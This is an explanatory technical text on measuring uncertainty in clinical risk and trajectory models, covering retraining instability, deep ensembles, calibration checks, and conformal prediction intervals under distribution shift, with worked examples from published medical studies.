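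Some of the drop in scores may be legitimate, because kidney function varies over the day and the deleted tests carry real information about the patient. But this cannot explain why two networks with the same design and the same data reacted so differently. In a preliminary experiment, D'Amour and colleagues trained a network without the time stamps, and it did just as well on ordinary test data. The training procedure had let the models rely on the time of day, though they did not need it, so a developer who knew about the problem could have removed the time stamps without lowering measured accuracy.

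### Retraining and comparing

The kidney study suggests a procedure that a developer can apply to most trajectory models:

1. Choose the patients on whom to compare the models. Held-out patients are a start, but the list should include patients from the hospital that will use the model and some with rare combinations of findings. Their outcomes need not be known, because the comparison uses only the forecasts.
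2. Retrain the model many times with new seeds and the same data. Then retrain it with new seeds and new bootstrap samples, each of which draws as many patients as the original dataset, with replacement.
3. Repeat this with other choices that the team could have defended, such as another type of model or another way of filling in missing values.
4. Discard any model whose held-out error is clearly worse than the best.
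5. Change the inputs in ways that should hardly affect the risk, such as moving a routine test by six hours, and in ways that should affect it, such as raising the creatinine.
6. Compare the risks patient by patient.

*Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare* (Miller and Blume, 2026) proposes two measures of how much retrained models disagree about a patient. The first is the width of the interval that contains the middle 95% of the patient's predicted risks across all the retrained models. The second is the flip rate, the share of model pairs whose predictions fall on opposite sides of a treatment threshold. If 30 of 100 models put a patient above the threshold and 70 put her below it, 30 × 70 = 2,100 of the 4,950 pairs disagree, so the flip rate is 42%. The highest possible rate with 100 models is just over 50%.

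Miller and Blume tried this on simulated patients whose true risks they knew, retraining each model 100 times. The models had nearly the same average accuracy. The table gives the average interval width, in percentage points, for patients with a true risk between 40% and 50%.

| Model | Training patients | New training sample | New seed only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, deterministic solver | 500 | 26.0 | 0 |
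| Logistic regression, random solver | 500 | 24.0 | 8.3 |
| Two-layer neural network | 500 | 49.1 | 13.7 |
| Logistic regression, deterministic solver | 5,000 | 8.1 | 0 |
| Logistic regression, random solver | 5,000 | 11.4 | 10.5 |
| Two-layer neural network | 5,000 | 15.4 | 9.3 |

In Miller and Blume's figures for the two-layer network, changing the seed produced 28% as much spread as resampling the data with 500 patients, and 60% as much with 5,000. They describe the two effects as comparable for networks, but the seed's effect was smaller at both sizes. A developer who tests only new seeds will therefore underestimate how much the forecasts could have differed, particularly with a small dataset.

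The logistic regressions show why varying the seed is a poor way to measure how much the data leave undetermined. With a deterministic solver, the seed has no effect, yet refitting on new samples of 500 patients moves the predicted risk over a range of 26 points. With a random solver, the seed matters even though the fitting problem has a single best answer, because the solver stops at slightly different places near it. A better solver would remove that spread without any more patient data.

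Miller and Blume also used records from GUSTO-I, a trial of heart attack treatments in which 7% of patients died within 30 days. In these data, the networks' forecasts varied most for high-risk patients, but much of this variation didn't change decisions. With a threshold of 7%, a patient whose estimated risk varies between 20% and 45% is always classed as high-risk. That range would still matter to a doctor who has to tell the patient what to expect.

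### How stable are published kinds of model?

Riley and colleagues used data from the same trial to show the effect of sample size. They fitted one model to 40,830 patients and another to 500, and repeated each fit on 10,000 bootstrap samples. The small-sample model gave one patient a 24% risk of death, with a 95% interval from about 8% to 58%. *Clinical prediction models and the multiverse of madness* (Riley, Pate and colleagues, 2023) examines this problem, and its "multiverse" is the set of models that other samples of patients could have produced. In slides for a 2025 talk, published by the statistical software company Stata, Riley's co-author Ensor gave an example in which a predicted risk of 25% was compatible with a true risk anywhere from 0% to 82.5%. Ensor recommends choosing a sample size that makes each patient's predicted risk stable, whereas the usual calculations are designed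 only to ensure good average performance.

The ovarian tumour study by Barreñada and colleagues, in which larger samples barely narrowed the spread caused by modelling choices, also measured how often models would disagree about treatment if a risk of 10% or more led to surgery. When only the training sample varied, an average of 6% of models recommended a different decision from the majority with 400 patients, and 1% did with 10,000. When the modelling choices and source hospital also varied, the share was 12% with 400 patients and 11% with 10,000. A bootstrap varies only the training sample, so on a large dataset it would have detected almost none of this disagreement.

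Equally accurate models can also disagree when the dataset has few variables. Yusufujiang, Andaur Navarro and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence*, fitted five types of model to the same six variables to predict deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot usually in the leg, in 6,087 patients with suspicious symptoms. Two logistic regressions and a neural network had the same AUROC of 0.84. These three gave more similar risks than the other two models did, but still placed patients near the treatment threshold on different sides of it. The random forest tended to give higher risks than the others, and the support vector machine lower ones. Yusufujiang and colleagues attribute part of the variation to differences in calibration, which a developer can detect and correct, so the raw spread across the five models overstates the disagreement due to limits in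 the data.

Few doctors know how to interpret the width of an interval. *Effective sample size quantifies uncertainty in individual risk* describes a method by Thomassen and colleagues that expresses it as a number of similar patients. A risk p with variance v is as precise as an average over p(1 − p)/v patients. For example, a risk of 20% with a standard error of 8 points is as precise as the death rate among 25 similar patients. Barreñada and colleagues suggest that a model might withhold forecasts that rest on fewer than ten such patients.

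This number depends on the assumptions of the model that produced the variance. In the lactate example, if we treat the range of 0.9 to 1.1 for model A's slope as a 95% interval, the formula gives about 2,800 similar patients at a lactate of 10, where the data contain none.

Some researchers try to remove instability during training. *Bootstrapping-based Regularisation for Reducing Individual Prediction Instability in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2026) uses bootstrap samples to make a model's predicted risks depend less on which patients happened to be in the training data. This is useful for ordinary patients, whose treatment shouldn't depend on chance differences in sampling. But making models agree also makes their disagreement a weaker warning about unfamiliar patients, because it adds no new evidence about those patients.

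### From disagreement to an uncertainty estimate

If models agree where data are plentiful and diverge elsewhere, their disagreement can serve as an estimate of epistemic uncertainty. The most common way to measure this disagreement is with a deep ensemble, a set of neural networks trained on the same data with the same settings but different random seeds. Each network predicts a new patient's risk, and the spread of the predictions is the uncertainty estimate.

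Monte Carlo dropout takes less computation than training several networks because it needs only one. Dropout randomly switches off some of a network's units at each training step, which discourages the network from relying too heavily on any one. For Monte Carlo dropout, the developer leaves dropout on after training and runs the same record through the network perhaps 100 times. Each run switches off different units and gives a slightly different risk. However, all the runs share one set of trained weights, so they tend to produce variations on a single solution, while separately trained networks can arrive at different ones. The developer also chooses what share of the units to switch off, and this choice affects the spread of the risks regardless of the data.

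Entropy, measured in bits, provides a way to separate disagreement from ordinary chance. The entropy of a risk p is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

It is zero when the risk is 0% or 100% and reaches its maximum of 1 bit at 50%. For K models with risks p₁, …, p_K and an average risk p̄,

H(p̄) − (1/K) [H(p₁) + … + H(p_K)] = epistemic uncertainty

The first term is the total uncertainty of the averaged forecast. The second is the average uncertainty of the individual models' forecasts, which estimates the aleatoric part. The difference is called mutual information because it measures how much an observer would learn from the outcome about which model is right.

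| Risks from two models | Average risk | Total (bits) | Aleatoric (bits) | Epistemic (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% and 90% | 50% | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 50% and 50% | 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 2% and 10% | 6% | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.02 |

The average prediction is 50% in each of the first two cases, so a doctor who sees only the average can't tell them apart. In the first, at least one model is badly wrong, and data from more patients of this kind would show which. In the second, the models agree on a probability of 50%, which may be correct.

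The third pair shows a weakness of the measure in medicine, where many treatment thresholds are low. If a risk of 5% is enough to justify treatment, the two models lead to opposite decisions but differ by only 0.02 bits. Risks of 41% and 59% give the same value, although both justify treatment. Developers should therefore report the flip rate next to the entropy.

A hospital can't retrain a commercial language model, but it can ask the model the same question repeatedly. Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Clinical Tasks with (Large) Language Models*, converted hospital records into text, asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the same yes-or-no question several times and computed the entropy of the answers. If a model answers yes half the time, the entropy is 1 bit. But every answer comes from the same trained model, so the entropy cannot separate the two kinds of uncertainty.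 The model may have correctly recognised a 50% risk, or it may be guessing. Chen and colleagues also pooled the two models' answers, which adds some useful disagreement between models, but two models are a small sample.

### Two hundred networks and one patient

*Analyzing the Role of Model Uncertainty for Electronic Health Records* (Dusenberry, Tran and colleagues, 2019) is the standard clinical demonstration of a deep ensemble. The team trained 200 recurrent networks to forecast death in hospital from records in a Boston intensive care database, changing only the random seed. On the test patients, the networks' AUROC averaged 0.862, with a standard deviation of 0.003. Most networks were also well calibrated, with an average calibration error of about 1.6 percentage points. For some patients, however, their predicted risks differed by as much as 57.5 percentage points.

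Dusenberry and colleagues then gave each network its own alarm threshold, set to identify 70% of the patients who died. Nearly all the networks produced the same decision for one patient they show, but the decisions for another were deeply split, so whether an alarm sounded would have depended on which seed the developer happened to use.

The choice of seed also affected how well a network performed for men relative to women. Across the 200 networks, precision-recall scores for men and for women had a correlation of −0.44, so a network that did better for men tended to do worse for women. A developer who picks a network by its overall score leaves its relative performance for the two groups to chance.

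Averaging the 200 forecasts hardly improved accuracy, giving an AUROC of 0.864. D'Amour and colleagues warn that averaging doesn't guarantee better behavior in a new setting, because the average includes any members of F* that extrapolate badly. They prefer to add requirements that rule those members out, such as that the kidney model not use the time of day.

A wide spread can reflect a patient's higher risk rather than unfamiliarity. Dusenberry and colleagues found that both the spread and mortality increased with age. A good part of the increase in spread could come from converting log-odds to probabilities. Suppose the networks disagree by half a unit of log-odds in either direction. Around a risk of 2%, this gives a range from 1.2% to 3.3%, but around 50% it gives a range from 38% to 62%. Sicker patients can thus show a wider spread even when they resemble the training data just as closely.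 A fairer test would compare patients with similar average predicted risks, or measure the spread in log-odds.

A second kind of model provided more direct evidence of a link between uncertainty and the amount of data. Dusenberry and colleagues trained a single network that represents each word of the clinical notes by a probability distribution instead of a fixed list of numbers. Common words such as "the", which occurs about 42,000 times, had the narrowest distributions, and words that occur a few hundred times had the widest. The method should produce roughly this pattern by design, since a word's distribution stays close to its starting point until enough data move it. The network has 7.2 million parameters and matched the accuracy of the ensemble, which needs 6.2 million for each of its members. This makes it attractive to developers who lack the computing resources to train a large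 model 200 times.

### When all the models are wrong together

Disagreement between models can reveal missing data only if the models can make different predictions where the data are missing. Ensemble members are often too similar to do this, because they share a design or even a large part of their weights. Chen and colleagues, for example, built ensembles from small output networks on top of one fixed model, which was trained on 2.57 million Stanford records to turn a patient's history into a list of numbers. If the fixed model gives an unusual patient nearly the same numbers as a common kind of patient, each output network will make nearly the same prediction for both, so the networks will disagree as little about the unusual patient as about the common one.

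In *Know Your Limits*, Ulmer and Cinà (2020) prove a more general result for ReLU networks. Hein and colleagues had shown that a single ReLU classifier becomes certain far from its training data, but not whether an ensemble would become more uncertain there. Ulmer and Cinà show that, beyond some point, an ensemble's uncertainty stops changing as inputs move farther from the training data.

Suppose one measurement, such as creatinine, increases without limit while the rest of the record stays the same. As in the proof by Hein and colleagues, the record eventually stays in one region, where each of the network's scores is a straight-line function of creatinine. If none of the slopes is zero, every score goes to plus or minus infinity, and the probabilities level off at fixed values. The same happens for each network in an ensemble, or each run with dropout, in its own outermost region. Ulmer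 and Cinà consider four measures of uncertainty: one minus the highest probability, the variance between models, the total entropy and the mutual information. All four depend only on the networks' probabilities, so they level off too.

Under the theorem, they can level off at a high value or a low one. If the slopes for death and survival also differ within each network, every network's predicted probability of death approaches 0 or 1, and the epistemic uncertainty depends only on how many networks forecast each outcome. In an ensemble of eight, it is 0 bits if all eight forecast death, 0.54 bits if one forecasts survival and 1 bit if they split evenly. An even split would be a useful warning. But if creatinine raised the risk throughout the training data, the networks are likely to agree, since all of them learned the same upward slope and continue it, and the ensemble is then most confident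 about the patients furthest from the training data.

Ulmer and Cinà illustrate this with points in two crescent-shaped groups. Single networks, ordinary ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout all produced large open areas of constant uncertainty. An ensemble trained to keep its members different did this to a much smaller extent. The proof has limited reach in hospitals because it does not cover categorical entries such as diagnosis codes, which make up much of a record, and because real measurements never go to infinity. Still, Ulmer and colleagues had found in 2020 that these uncertainty estimates missed clinically distinct groups of patients, which the theorem may help explain.

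### Disagreement as a warning sign

In *Towards Trustworthy AI in Healthcare*, an ensemble that relied on disagreement between its models missed more of the altered intensive-care records than a network that also estimates distance from the training data. The two methods predicted death in hospital about equally well, each with an AUROC of about 0.85 on a benchmark of 21,139 patients, using 17 variables from the first 48 hours of intensive care.

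The distance-based method is a spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process. It limits how much each layer can stretch or shrink the differences between records, so that two patients who differ at the input still differ inside the network. A Gaussian process then computes a variance that grows with distance from the training patients. An ensemble has no such mechanism, so it detects unfamiliar patients only when its members disagree. In the study, some records still passed the ensemble's check after random numbers had replaced more than half of their entries. In a simple test with two crescents of points, the ensemble was also confident in part of the empty gap between them, while the distance-based method detected every point away from the data.

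The distance-based method was far from perfect on hospital records, and the study suggests two reasons, both in the network itself. First, the attention layers in standard transformers, which weigh the entries of a record against each other, do not preserve distances. Second, the final step averages over all entries, so a few unusual ones may be lost among hundreds of routine heart rates. The results favor measuring distance over relying on disagreement between models, but only if the network preserves the relevant differences between records.

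*Quantifying Epistemic Uncertainty in Predictions for Safer Health AI Performance* (2025) tested Monte Carlo dropout on real changes in data from Mexican COVID-19 patients. A neural network received new training data in quarterly batches and then classified patients from other periods. For each training period, the researchers set a threshold at the 95th percentile of the spread across dropout runs, so that it would flag 5% of the training patients. They then applied it to every combination of training and test period. The network performed consistently better on patients below the threshold, and its performance on them hardly changed over time. The flagged patients accounted for most of the errors.

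The method needs no retraining, and a real epidemic is a better test than artificial records. Its usefulness depends on how many patients it flags. A threshold set to flag 5% of patients in one quarter may flag many more when the disease or the population has changed, and performance among the rest is bound to look stable if flagging removes most of the difficult cases. Errors also concentrate among patients with a predicted risk near 50%, where the spread between dropout runs tends to be widest for purely arithmetical reasons. To show that dropout detects unfamiliar patients, a developer would have to show that it catches more errors than flagging the same number of patients based only on how close their predicted risk is to 50%.

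## Checking calibration and the coverage of prediction intervals

Retraining shows how much a model's forecasts could have differed, but checking whether the forecasts are right requires patients with known outcomes. The developer uses these patients to check the calibration of predicted risks and the coverage of prediction intervals. Coverage is the share of patients whose true outcome falls inside the interval.

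### Three checks on predicted risks

To draw a calibration curve, the developer sorts patients by predicted risk, divides them into groups (often ten), and plots the share of each group that had the event against the group's mean predicted risk. If the model is well calibrated, the points lie close to the diagonal.

The calibration slope reduces the curve to a single number. The developer fits the line

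log-odds of the event = a + b × log-odds of the predicted risk

to the outcomes. Good calibration gives a = 0 and b = 1, and a slope below 1 means that the predictions are too extreme. If a = 0 and b = 0.5, for example, the event occurs in 75% of patients with a predicted risk of 90%, and in 25% of those with a predicted risk of 10%.

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between the curve and the diagonal. With n_b of the n patients in bin b, it is

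ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |observed share in bin b − mean predicted risk in bin b|

A model can rank patients perfectly and still have a large ECE. Eniolade (2026), in *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction*, trained five types of classifier to recognise chronic kidney disease, using records of 400 patients from a hospital in Vellore, India. All five had an AUROC of 1.00 on the 61 test patients, but the logistic regression had an ECE of 0.345, so its predicted risks were off by about 35 percentage points on average. Isotonic regression, which adjusts predicted risks with a rising step function fitted to other patients, cut the ECE to 0.022.

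The improvement did not carry over to 97 hospital patients in Boston, where the five models had ECEs between 0.68 and 0.76 and AUROCs close to 0.5. A model that gave everyone a risk near 100% would have an ECE of about 0.76, because only 24% of these patients had the disease. Part of the failure probably comes from how the datasets were matched. Seven of the 24 inputs were missing in Boston, and Eniolade filled them with typical values from the Indian data, in which 62.5% of patients had the disease. Creatinine was one of the inputs and also defined the disease in Boston, so a model that used it properly should have ranked these patients well.

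A failure on this scale is easy to see, but one confined to a small group of unfamiliar patients is much harder to detect because errors in opposite directions cancel within a bin. Suppose a model predicts a 10% risk of death for each of 2,000 patients, and 40 of them are unlike anyone in the training data.

| Patients with a predicted risk of 10% | Number | Deaths | Observed risk |
|---|---|---|---|
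| Familiar | 1,960 | 180 | 9.2% |
| Unfamiliar | 40 | 20 | 50% |
| All | 2,000 | 200 | 10% |

This bin lies exactly on the diagonal and adds nothing to the ECE, although the model underestimates the risk of the 40 patients by a factor of five. More bins would not help, because all 2,000 patients have the same predicted risk. To find the problem, the developer has to separate the 40 from the rest using something else in their records.

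A low ECE also means little when the event is rare, because a model that predicted the event's overall frequency for every patient would have an ECE near zero. *Disentangling Monitor Hardware Artifacts and Smoothing Lag* (Jia, 2026) reports an ECE of 0.001 for a model that forecasts burst suppression, a state of near-silent brain activity under anaesthesia. The event followed in only 1.9% of the time windows tested.

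### Split conformal prediction

Forecasts of measurements such as blood pressure need an interval. Split conformal prediction can build one around the point predictions of any model. The steps, as *Conformal Prediction Algorithms for Time Series Forecasting* (2026) sets them out, are:

1. Divide past patients into a training set and a calibration set.
2. Fit the model to the training set only.
3. Compute the absolute error of the forecast for each of the n calibration patients, and sort the errors.
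4. Choose a target coverage of 1 − α and take the k-th smallest error, q, where k = (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up.
5. For a new patient with forecast ŷ, report the interval from ŷ − q to ŷ + q.

With 99 calibration patients and a 90% target, k is 0.9 × 100 = 90, so the 90th smallest error is the half-width of the interval. If that error is 12 mmHg and the model forecasts a blood pressure of 80, the interval runs from 68 to 92.

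The coverage guarantee comes from ranking the new patient's error, still unknown, together with the 99 calibration errors. If the new patient is exchangeable with the calibration patients, meaning that any order of the 100 is equally probable, the new error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It therefore has a 90% probability of being among the 90 smallest, in which case the interval contains the true value. This holds even for a poor model, whose larger errors make the interval wider. The method also needs enough calibration patients. With only eight, k would be 9, but there is no ninth error, so the interval must be infinitely wide.

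An interval built this way is guaranteed to contain the outcome with a probability of at least 90%, averaged over random draws of the calibration patients and of one new patient exchangeable with them. The guarantee does not apply to each particular set of 99 calibration patients. The share of future patients covered varies between such sets with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points, so one hospital might get 86% and another 94%. With 1,000 calibration patients, the standard deviation falls to about 1 point.

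These must be 1,000 different patients, because 1,000 readings from ten patients contain little information about how errors vary between people. Jia also points out that pooling readings from operations of unequal length breaks exchangeability between patients.

### What 90% on average can hide

Suppose 5% of patients are out of support and their intervals contain the true value only 40% of the time. These patients contribute 0.05 × 0.40 = 2 percentage points to overall coverage. To reach 90% overall, the other 95% of patients must contribute the remaining 88 points, which requires coverage of 0.88 / 0.95 = 92.6%. The 90% guarantee then holds even though most out-of-support patients get an interval that misses the true value.

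This example assumes that the calibration set contains the same 5% of unfamiliar patients. If it contains none, the other patients get 90% coverage and overall coverage drops to 87.5%. A check on 400 patients could easily miss the difference, because chance alone moves the result by about 1.5 points. But if the developer knew which 20 of the 400 were unfamiliar and found only eight of them covered, the problem would be obvious, because a result that low has a probability of less than one in a million when true coverage is 90%.

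The basic method also gives every patient an interval of the same width, which is too narrow for hard cases. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction via Bayesian Uncertainty Weighting for Hierarchical Healthcare Data* (2026) applied the basic method to length of hospital stay with a 95% target. Every interval was about 16 days wide, and coverage in the hardest fifth of cases was roughly 82%. Varying the width with a Bayesian estimate of the uncertainty for each patient raised this to 90.9%. Intervals from the Bayesian estimate alone averaged 0.75 days, which was far too narrow, so the conformal step was still needed.

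To vary the interval's width between patients, a developer can divide the error for each calibration patient by the model's uncertainty estimate σ for that patient, find the quantile q of these ratios, and report ŷ ± qσ. *Towards Trustworthy Vital Sign Forecasting* (2025) also combines uncertainty estimates with conformal calibration in forecasts of vital signs. But calibration multiplies every σ by the same q, so it cannot correct a σ that is wrong for one kind of patient. For example, if q is 2 and an ensemble's members agree about an unfamiliar patient, so that σ is 1 mmHg, the interval is ±2 mmHg however large the real error is.

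### Why no method covers every kind of patient

A doctor would like 90% coverage for the patient in front of her, given everything in that patient's record, but average coverage does not guarantee this. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) explain in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* that intervals with 95% average coverage could be wrong for every patient under 25, as long as coverage among older patients is high enough to compensate.

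Earlier work proved that coverage for every individual record is impossible without assumptions about how outcomes depend on the record. If measurements vary continuously, no past patient has exactly the same values as the new one, so the data cannot rule out completely different outcomes at exactly those values. A method that must be right in every such case has to return intervals of infinite expected length. *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control* (2025) reports that similar results apply to the average outcome of patients with a given record, which for a yes-or-no event is the patient's risk.

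Barber and colleagues then considered a weaker requirement, 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least 10% of patients. Intervals with 99.5% average coverage meet it because they miss only 0.5% of all patients. Even if every miss falls in a single group of 10%, that group has a miss rate of 5%. Such intervals are very wide, but the paper's main theorem shows that no method can guarantee this coverage for all such groups with substantially narrower intervals.

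As groups get smaller, the number of calibration patients needed rises quickly and the intervals get wider. To guarantee 90% coverage in every group of at least 0.5% of patients, this approach needs an average coverage of 99.95%. Under the quantile rule, that requires at least 1,999 calibration patients. With exactly 1,999, the interval's half-width equals the largest error among those patients.

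Assumptions make the problem easier. If risk changes smoothly with lactate, data from patients with a lactate of 3.9 help estimate the risk at 4.0. They help much less at 10, unless the developer also assumes how the curve continues.

A developer can also guarantee coverage for a few groups chosen in advance. Mondrian calibration does this by computing a separate quantile for each group, such as patients over 65. The groups can also be based on the forecast. In *In-sample calibration yields conformal calibration guarantees* (2025), two methods of this kind produced intervals for length of stay in intensive care with correct coverage both overall and at each predicted value. But a familiar and an unfamiliar patient can have the same predicted value. Each group also needs at least nine calibration patients for a finite 90% interval, and few out-of-support patients belong to a group that is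 large enough and easy to define in advance.

### Reweighting for a different population

When the new hospital has a different mix of patients, a developer can give more weight to calibration patients of the kinds that are more common there. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, define the weight w(x) as the probability density of record x in the new population divided by its density in the calibration population. The calibration patients, with records x₁, …, x_n, and the new patient, with record x, then get shares of the total weight:

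share of calibration patient i = w(x_i) / [w(x₁) + … + w(x_n) + w(x)]

share of the new patient = w(x) / [w(x₁) + … + w(x_n) + w(x)]

The method adds up the patients' shares in order of error, from smallest to largest, and sets the half-width to the error at which the total reaches 90%. The new patient's error is unknown, so the method treats it as infinite.

In a test on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wings, ordinary 90% prediction intervals covered 90.2% of test cases from the original mix and 82.2% after the mix changed. With the correct weights, coverage returned to 90.8%, but it varied more from trial to trial because a few cases had most of the total weight. A common formula for the equivalent number of equally weighted patients is (Σw)² / Σw², where w is each patient's weight. If nine of 99 patients in the calibration set have a weight of 10 and the other 90 have a weight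 of 0.1, the set is equivalent to only about 11 equally weighted patients.

The theorem requires two conditions. First, patients with the same record must have the same distribution of outcomes in the calibration population and the new one. Second, every kind of patient in the new population must have some chance of appearing in the calibration population. If one kind has no chance of appearing there, calculating its weight means dividing by zero, and reweighting other patients cannot supply the missing prediction errors.

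The method handles patients near this boundary correctly if the weights are right. Suppose all 99 calibration patients have a weight of 1. Once the new patient's weight exceeds 11, that patient's share of the total weight is over 10%, and the interval becomes infinitely wide. But developers have to estimate the weights, and they often cap them. Jia restricts them to between 0.2 and 10. With a cap of 10 in this example, the interval stays finite even for the most unfamiliar patient, so the warning is lost.

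Weights are hard to estimate for records with many variables, and *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) notes that correct coverage requires the weights to be known exactly or approximated well. Results on medical data have been disappointing. In *A Generalizable and Interpretable Framework for Molecular Subtype Classification*, a study of pancreatic tumours, coverage in a new cohort was 84.7% both with and without reweighting, against a target of 95%.

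In *Making Conformal Predictors Robust in Healthcare Settings*, Chatterjee, Razin and colleagues (2026) found no benefit from reweighting either when classifying EEGs, which are recordings of the brain's electrical activity. They also tried neighbourhood conformal prediction, which calibrates each new sample on the most similar calibration samples. In a task with six possible labels and a coverage target of 80%, this method achieved 87% coverage when they divided samples at random, compared with 53% for the standard method.

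The 53% coverage is suspicious because a random division makes calibration and test samples exchangeable, so standard conformal prediction should reach about 80% with any classifier. Something else must have gone wrong in that comparison, so the gain of 34 percentage points is weak evidence for the neighbourhood method. In the more relevant test, which used different patients for calibration and testing, every method fell well short of its target coverage on the six-label task and somewhat short on an easier two-label task. The neighbourhood method produced prediction sets that were too small, perhaps because even the nearest calibration samples were not very similar to the new patients.

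The dependable remedy is to collect outcomes at the new hospital and recalibrate. *High performance white blood cell classification using ensemble CNNs* did this with 1,000 images from an outside dataset, and coverage on another 1,000 was 90.2% against a 90% target. Recalibrating restores average coverage for the new source, but coverage still falls short for patients who are rare there too.

### Prediction sets for patients who may die

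For a yes-or-no outcome such as death, a conformal method returns a set of labels instead of an interval. The set can contain survival, death, both or neither, and it covers the patient if it includes the actual outcome.

Overall coverage can be high even when the misses fall almost entirely on patients who die. *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (You, Ou and colleagues, 2026) studied 106,488 intensive-care records from 82 American hospitals, using one threshold for patients with a certain measurement on record and another for those without it. Overall coverage was 89.5%, but only 16.1% of the patients who died had a prediction set that included death. Fewer than 11% of patients died, so a method could miss nearly all the deaths and still cover about 90% of patients. Dividing every patient's predicted odds by four and recalibrating lowered coverage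 of deaths to 2.4%, while overall coverage and the AUROC barely changed.

Calibrating by both outcome and predicted risk raised the coverage of deaths to 90.8%, but 63.7% of patients then got a prediction set that included both outcomes, from which a doctor learns only that the prediction is uncertain.

You et al. also found that pooling data from several hospitals can make a method look better than it is. Their separate thresholds brought coverage closer to the target in the pooled data, but most of the benefit disappeared when they evaluated each hospital on its own. Coverage that is too low at one hospital can cancel coverage that is too high at another, so developers should report coverage for each hospital.

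Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024) describe CPMORS in *Development and Validation of an Interpretable Conformal Predictor*. The model uses data from the first day of intensive care to predict whether patients with sepsis will die in hospital. They calibrated it separately for patients who died and patients who survived. At 90% confidence, they report errors in 10.5% of 4,187 patients from the Boston hospital that supplied the training data, compared with 34.6% for point predictions. Among 10,362 patients from other American hospitals, the error rates were 11.8% and 43.8%.

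These comparisons make the conformal method look better than it is. It gave 1,229 of the Boston patients a set containing both outcomes, which can never be wrong. Of its 2,958 definite predictions in Boston, 438 (14.8%) were wrong, as were 1,221 of 6,358 (19.2%) at the other hospitals. Yang and colleagues also chose the threshold for the point predictions to match the conformal method's error rate among patients who died, which made the point predictions wrong for 39.2% of survivors in Boston. The overall error rate is a poor measure here, because predicting survival for everyone would have been wrong for only 16.5% of the Boston patients but would have missed every death.

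The published counts also show how often each kind of set was wrong.

| Outcome named | Boston patients | Wrong | Patients elsewhere | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survival only | 2,200 | 77 (3.5%) | 4,509 | 224 (5.0%) |
| Death only | 758 | 361 (47.6%) | 1,849 | 997 (53.9%) |
| Both | 1,229 | 0 | 4,004 | 0 |

At a stated confidence of 90%, about half the patients with a definite forecast of death survived. This is consistent with the guarantee, which limits errors to about 10% among patients who die and 10% among those who survive. There were five times as many survivors as deaths, so a 10% error rate among survivors produces almost as many false forecasts of death as correct ones. Yang and colleagues reasonably propose treating these forecasts as red flags that deserve the most attention. A doctor who took "90% confidence" to mean a 90% risk of death could do great harm.

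The method held up reasonably well at the other hospitals, where the error rate rose by little more than a percentage point. The share of patients with both outcomes in their set rose from 29.4% to 38.6%, and a hospital could take such a rise as a sign that its population differs from the training data. But the method could not identify which patients were unfamiliar. Yang and colleagues write that an empty set typically marks a patient who differs from the training data, yet no patient in either group had an empty set, although 93 of the 103 input variables differed significantly between the two databases.

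No patient could have received an empty set at that confidence level. The set depends only on the predicted risk and two thresholds. Suppose it includes survival when the risk is at most 30% and death when the risk is at least 12%. Patients between 12% and 30% get both outcomes, and everyone else gets one. A set could be empty only if the survival threshold were below the death threshold and the patient's risk fell between them. A patient whose record is unlike any other therefore still gets a confident forecast of death if the predicted risk is 99.8%, as in model A at a lactate of 10. The sepsis system COMPOSER uses conformal p-values to reject inputs rather than to form intervals.

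### Forecasts over time

A trajectory model makes many forecasts for each patient. If it predicts blood pressure for each of the next six hours, and each interval has 90% coverage, the probability that all six intervals contain the true values could be as low as 40%. It would be 53% if the errors were independent. *Online conformal inference for multi-step time series forecasting* (2024) describes a simple correction for recurrent networks that divides the permitted error rate by the number of forecasts. Each interval then needs 98.3% coverage, which requires at least 59 calibration patients. The 90% guarantee for all six intervals together still requires the new patient's whole series to be exchangeable with the earlier ones.

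For blood pressure, the outcome is known soon after the forecast, so a method can learn from its misses. Adaptive conformal inference updates the permitted miss rate α_t after each forecast:

α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − miss_t)

Here miss_t is 1 if the interval missed and 0 otherwise, and γ sets how much each result changes the permitted miss rate. With a 10% target and γ = 0.05, a miss lowers the permitted rate from 10% to 5.5%, which widens the next interval. Each interval that contains the outcome raises the rate by half a percentage point, so nine successes offset one miss, and the long-run miss rate settles near 10%.

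Jia tested an online method of this kind, along with several others, on recordings of operations under anaesthesia in Seoul. The models forecast blood pressure 30 seconds ahead and gave a lower limit that the pressure should fall below only 5% of the time. Standard calibration used data from the stable middle part of 315 patients' operations. In 524 new operations, pressure fell below the limit 5.1% of the time. For patients aged 65 or over whose pressure was measured with an arm cuff, it did so 7.6% of the time, and 9.9% of the time while patients were being anaesthetised or waking up.

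Reweighting combined with separate calibration by age and type of monitor brought the failure rate for these patients below 3% in every phase. But the limits lay 13.4 mmHg from the forecast on average and failed only 1.4% of the time overall, so they were much more conservative than intended. The online method came closest to the target, with a failure rate of 4.95% and an average distance of 8.9 mmHg. Reweighting alone did little for another group, older patients with a pressure sensor in an artery. Limits on burst suppression failed in 8.2% of their forecasts before reweighting and 7.2% after. Jia explains that ageing makes burst suppression more variable, while reweighting corrects only for a change in the mix of patients.

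Both repairs can still fail for unfamiliar patients. Separate calibration worked because Jia knew which groups to protect and had calibration patients in each. Online adaptation starts from other patients' errors, so its first intervals for an unfamiliar patient may be far too narrow. It also depends on quick feedback, which is unavailable when forecasting death in hospital.

To check whether coverage is uneven between patients, a developer can calculate each patient's coverage over time and average it over the tenth of patients with the lowest values. *Conformal Prediction Intervals with Temporal Dependence* (2022) calls this tail coverage. Some of the shortfall is due to chance. With 20 independent forecasts per patient and true coverage of 90% for everyone, the lowest tenth would still average about 77%. The developer should therefore compare the result with a simulation in which every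 patient has 90% coverage, not with 90% itself.

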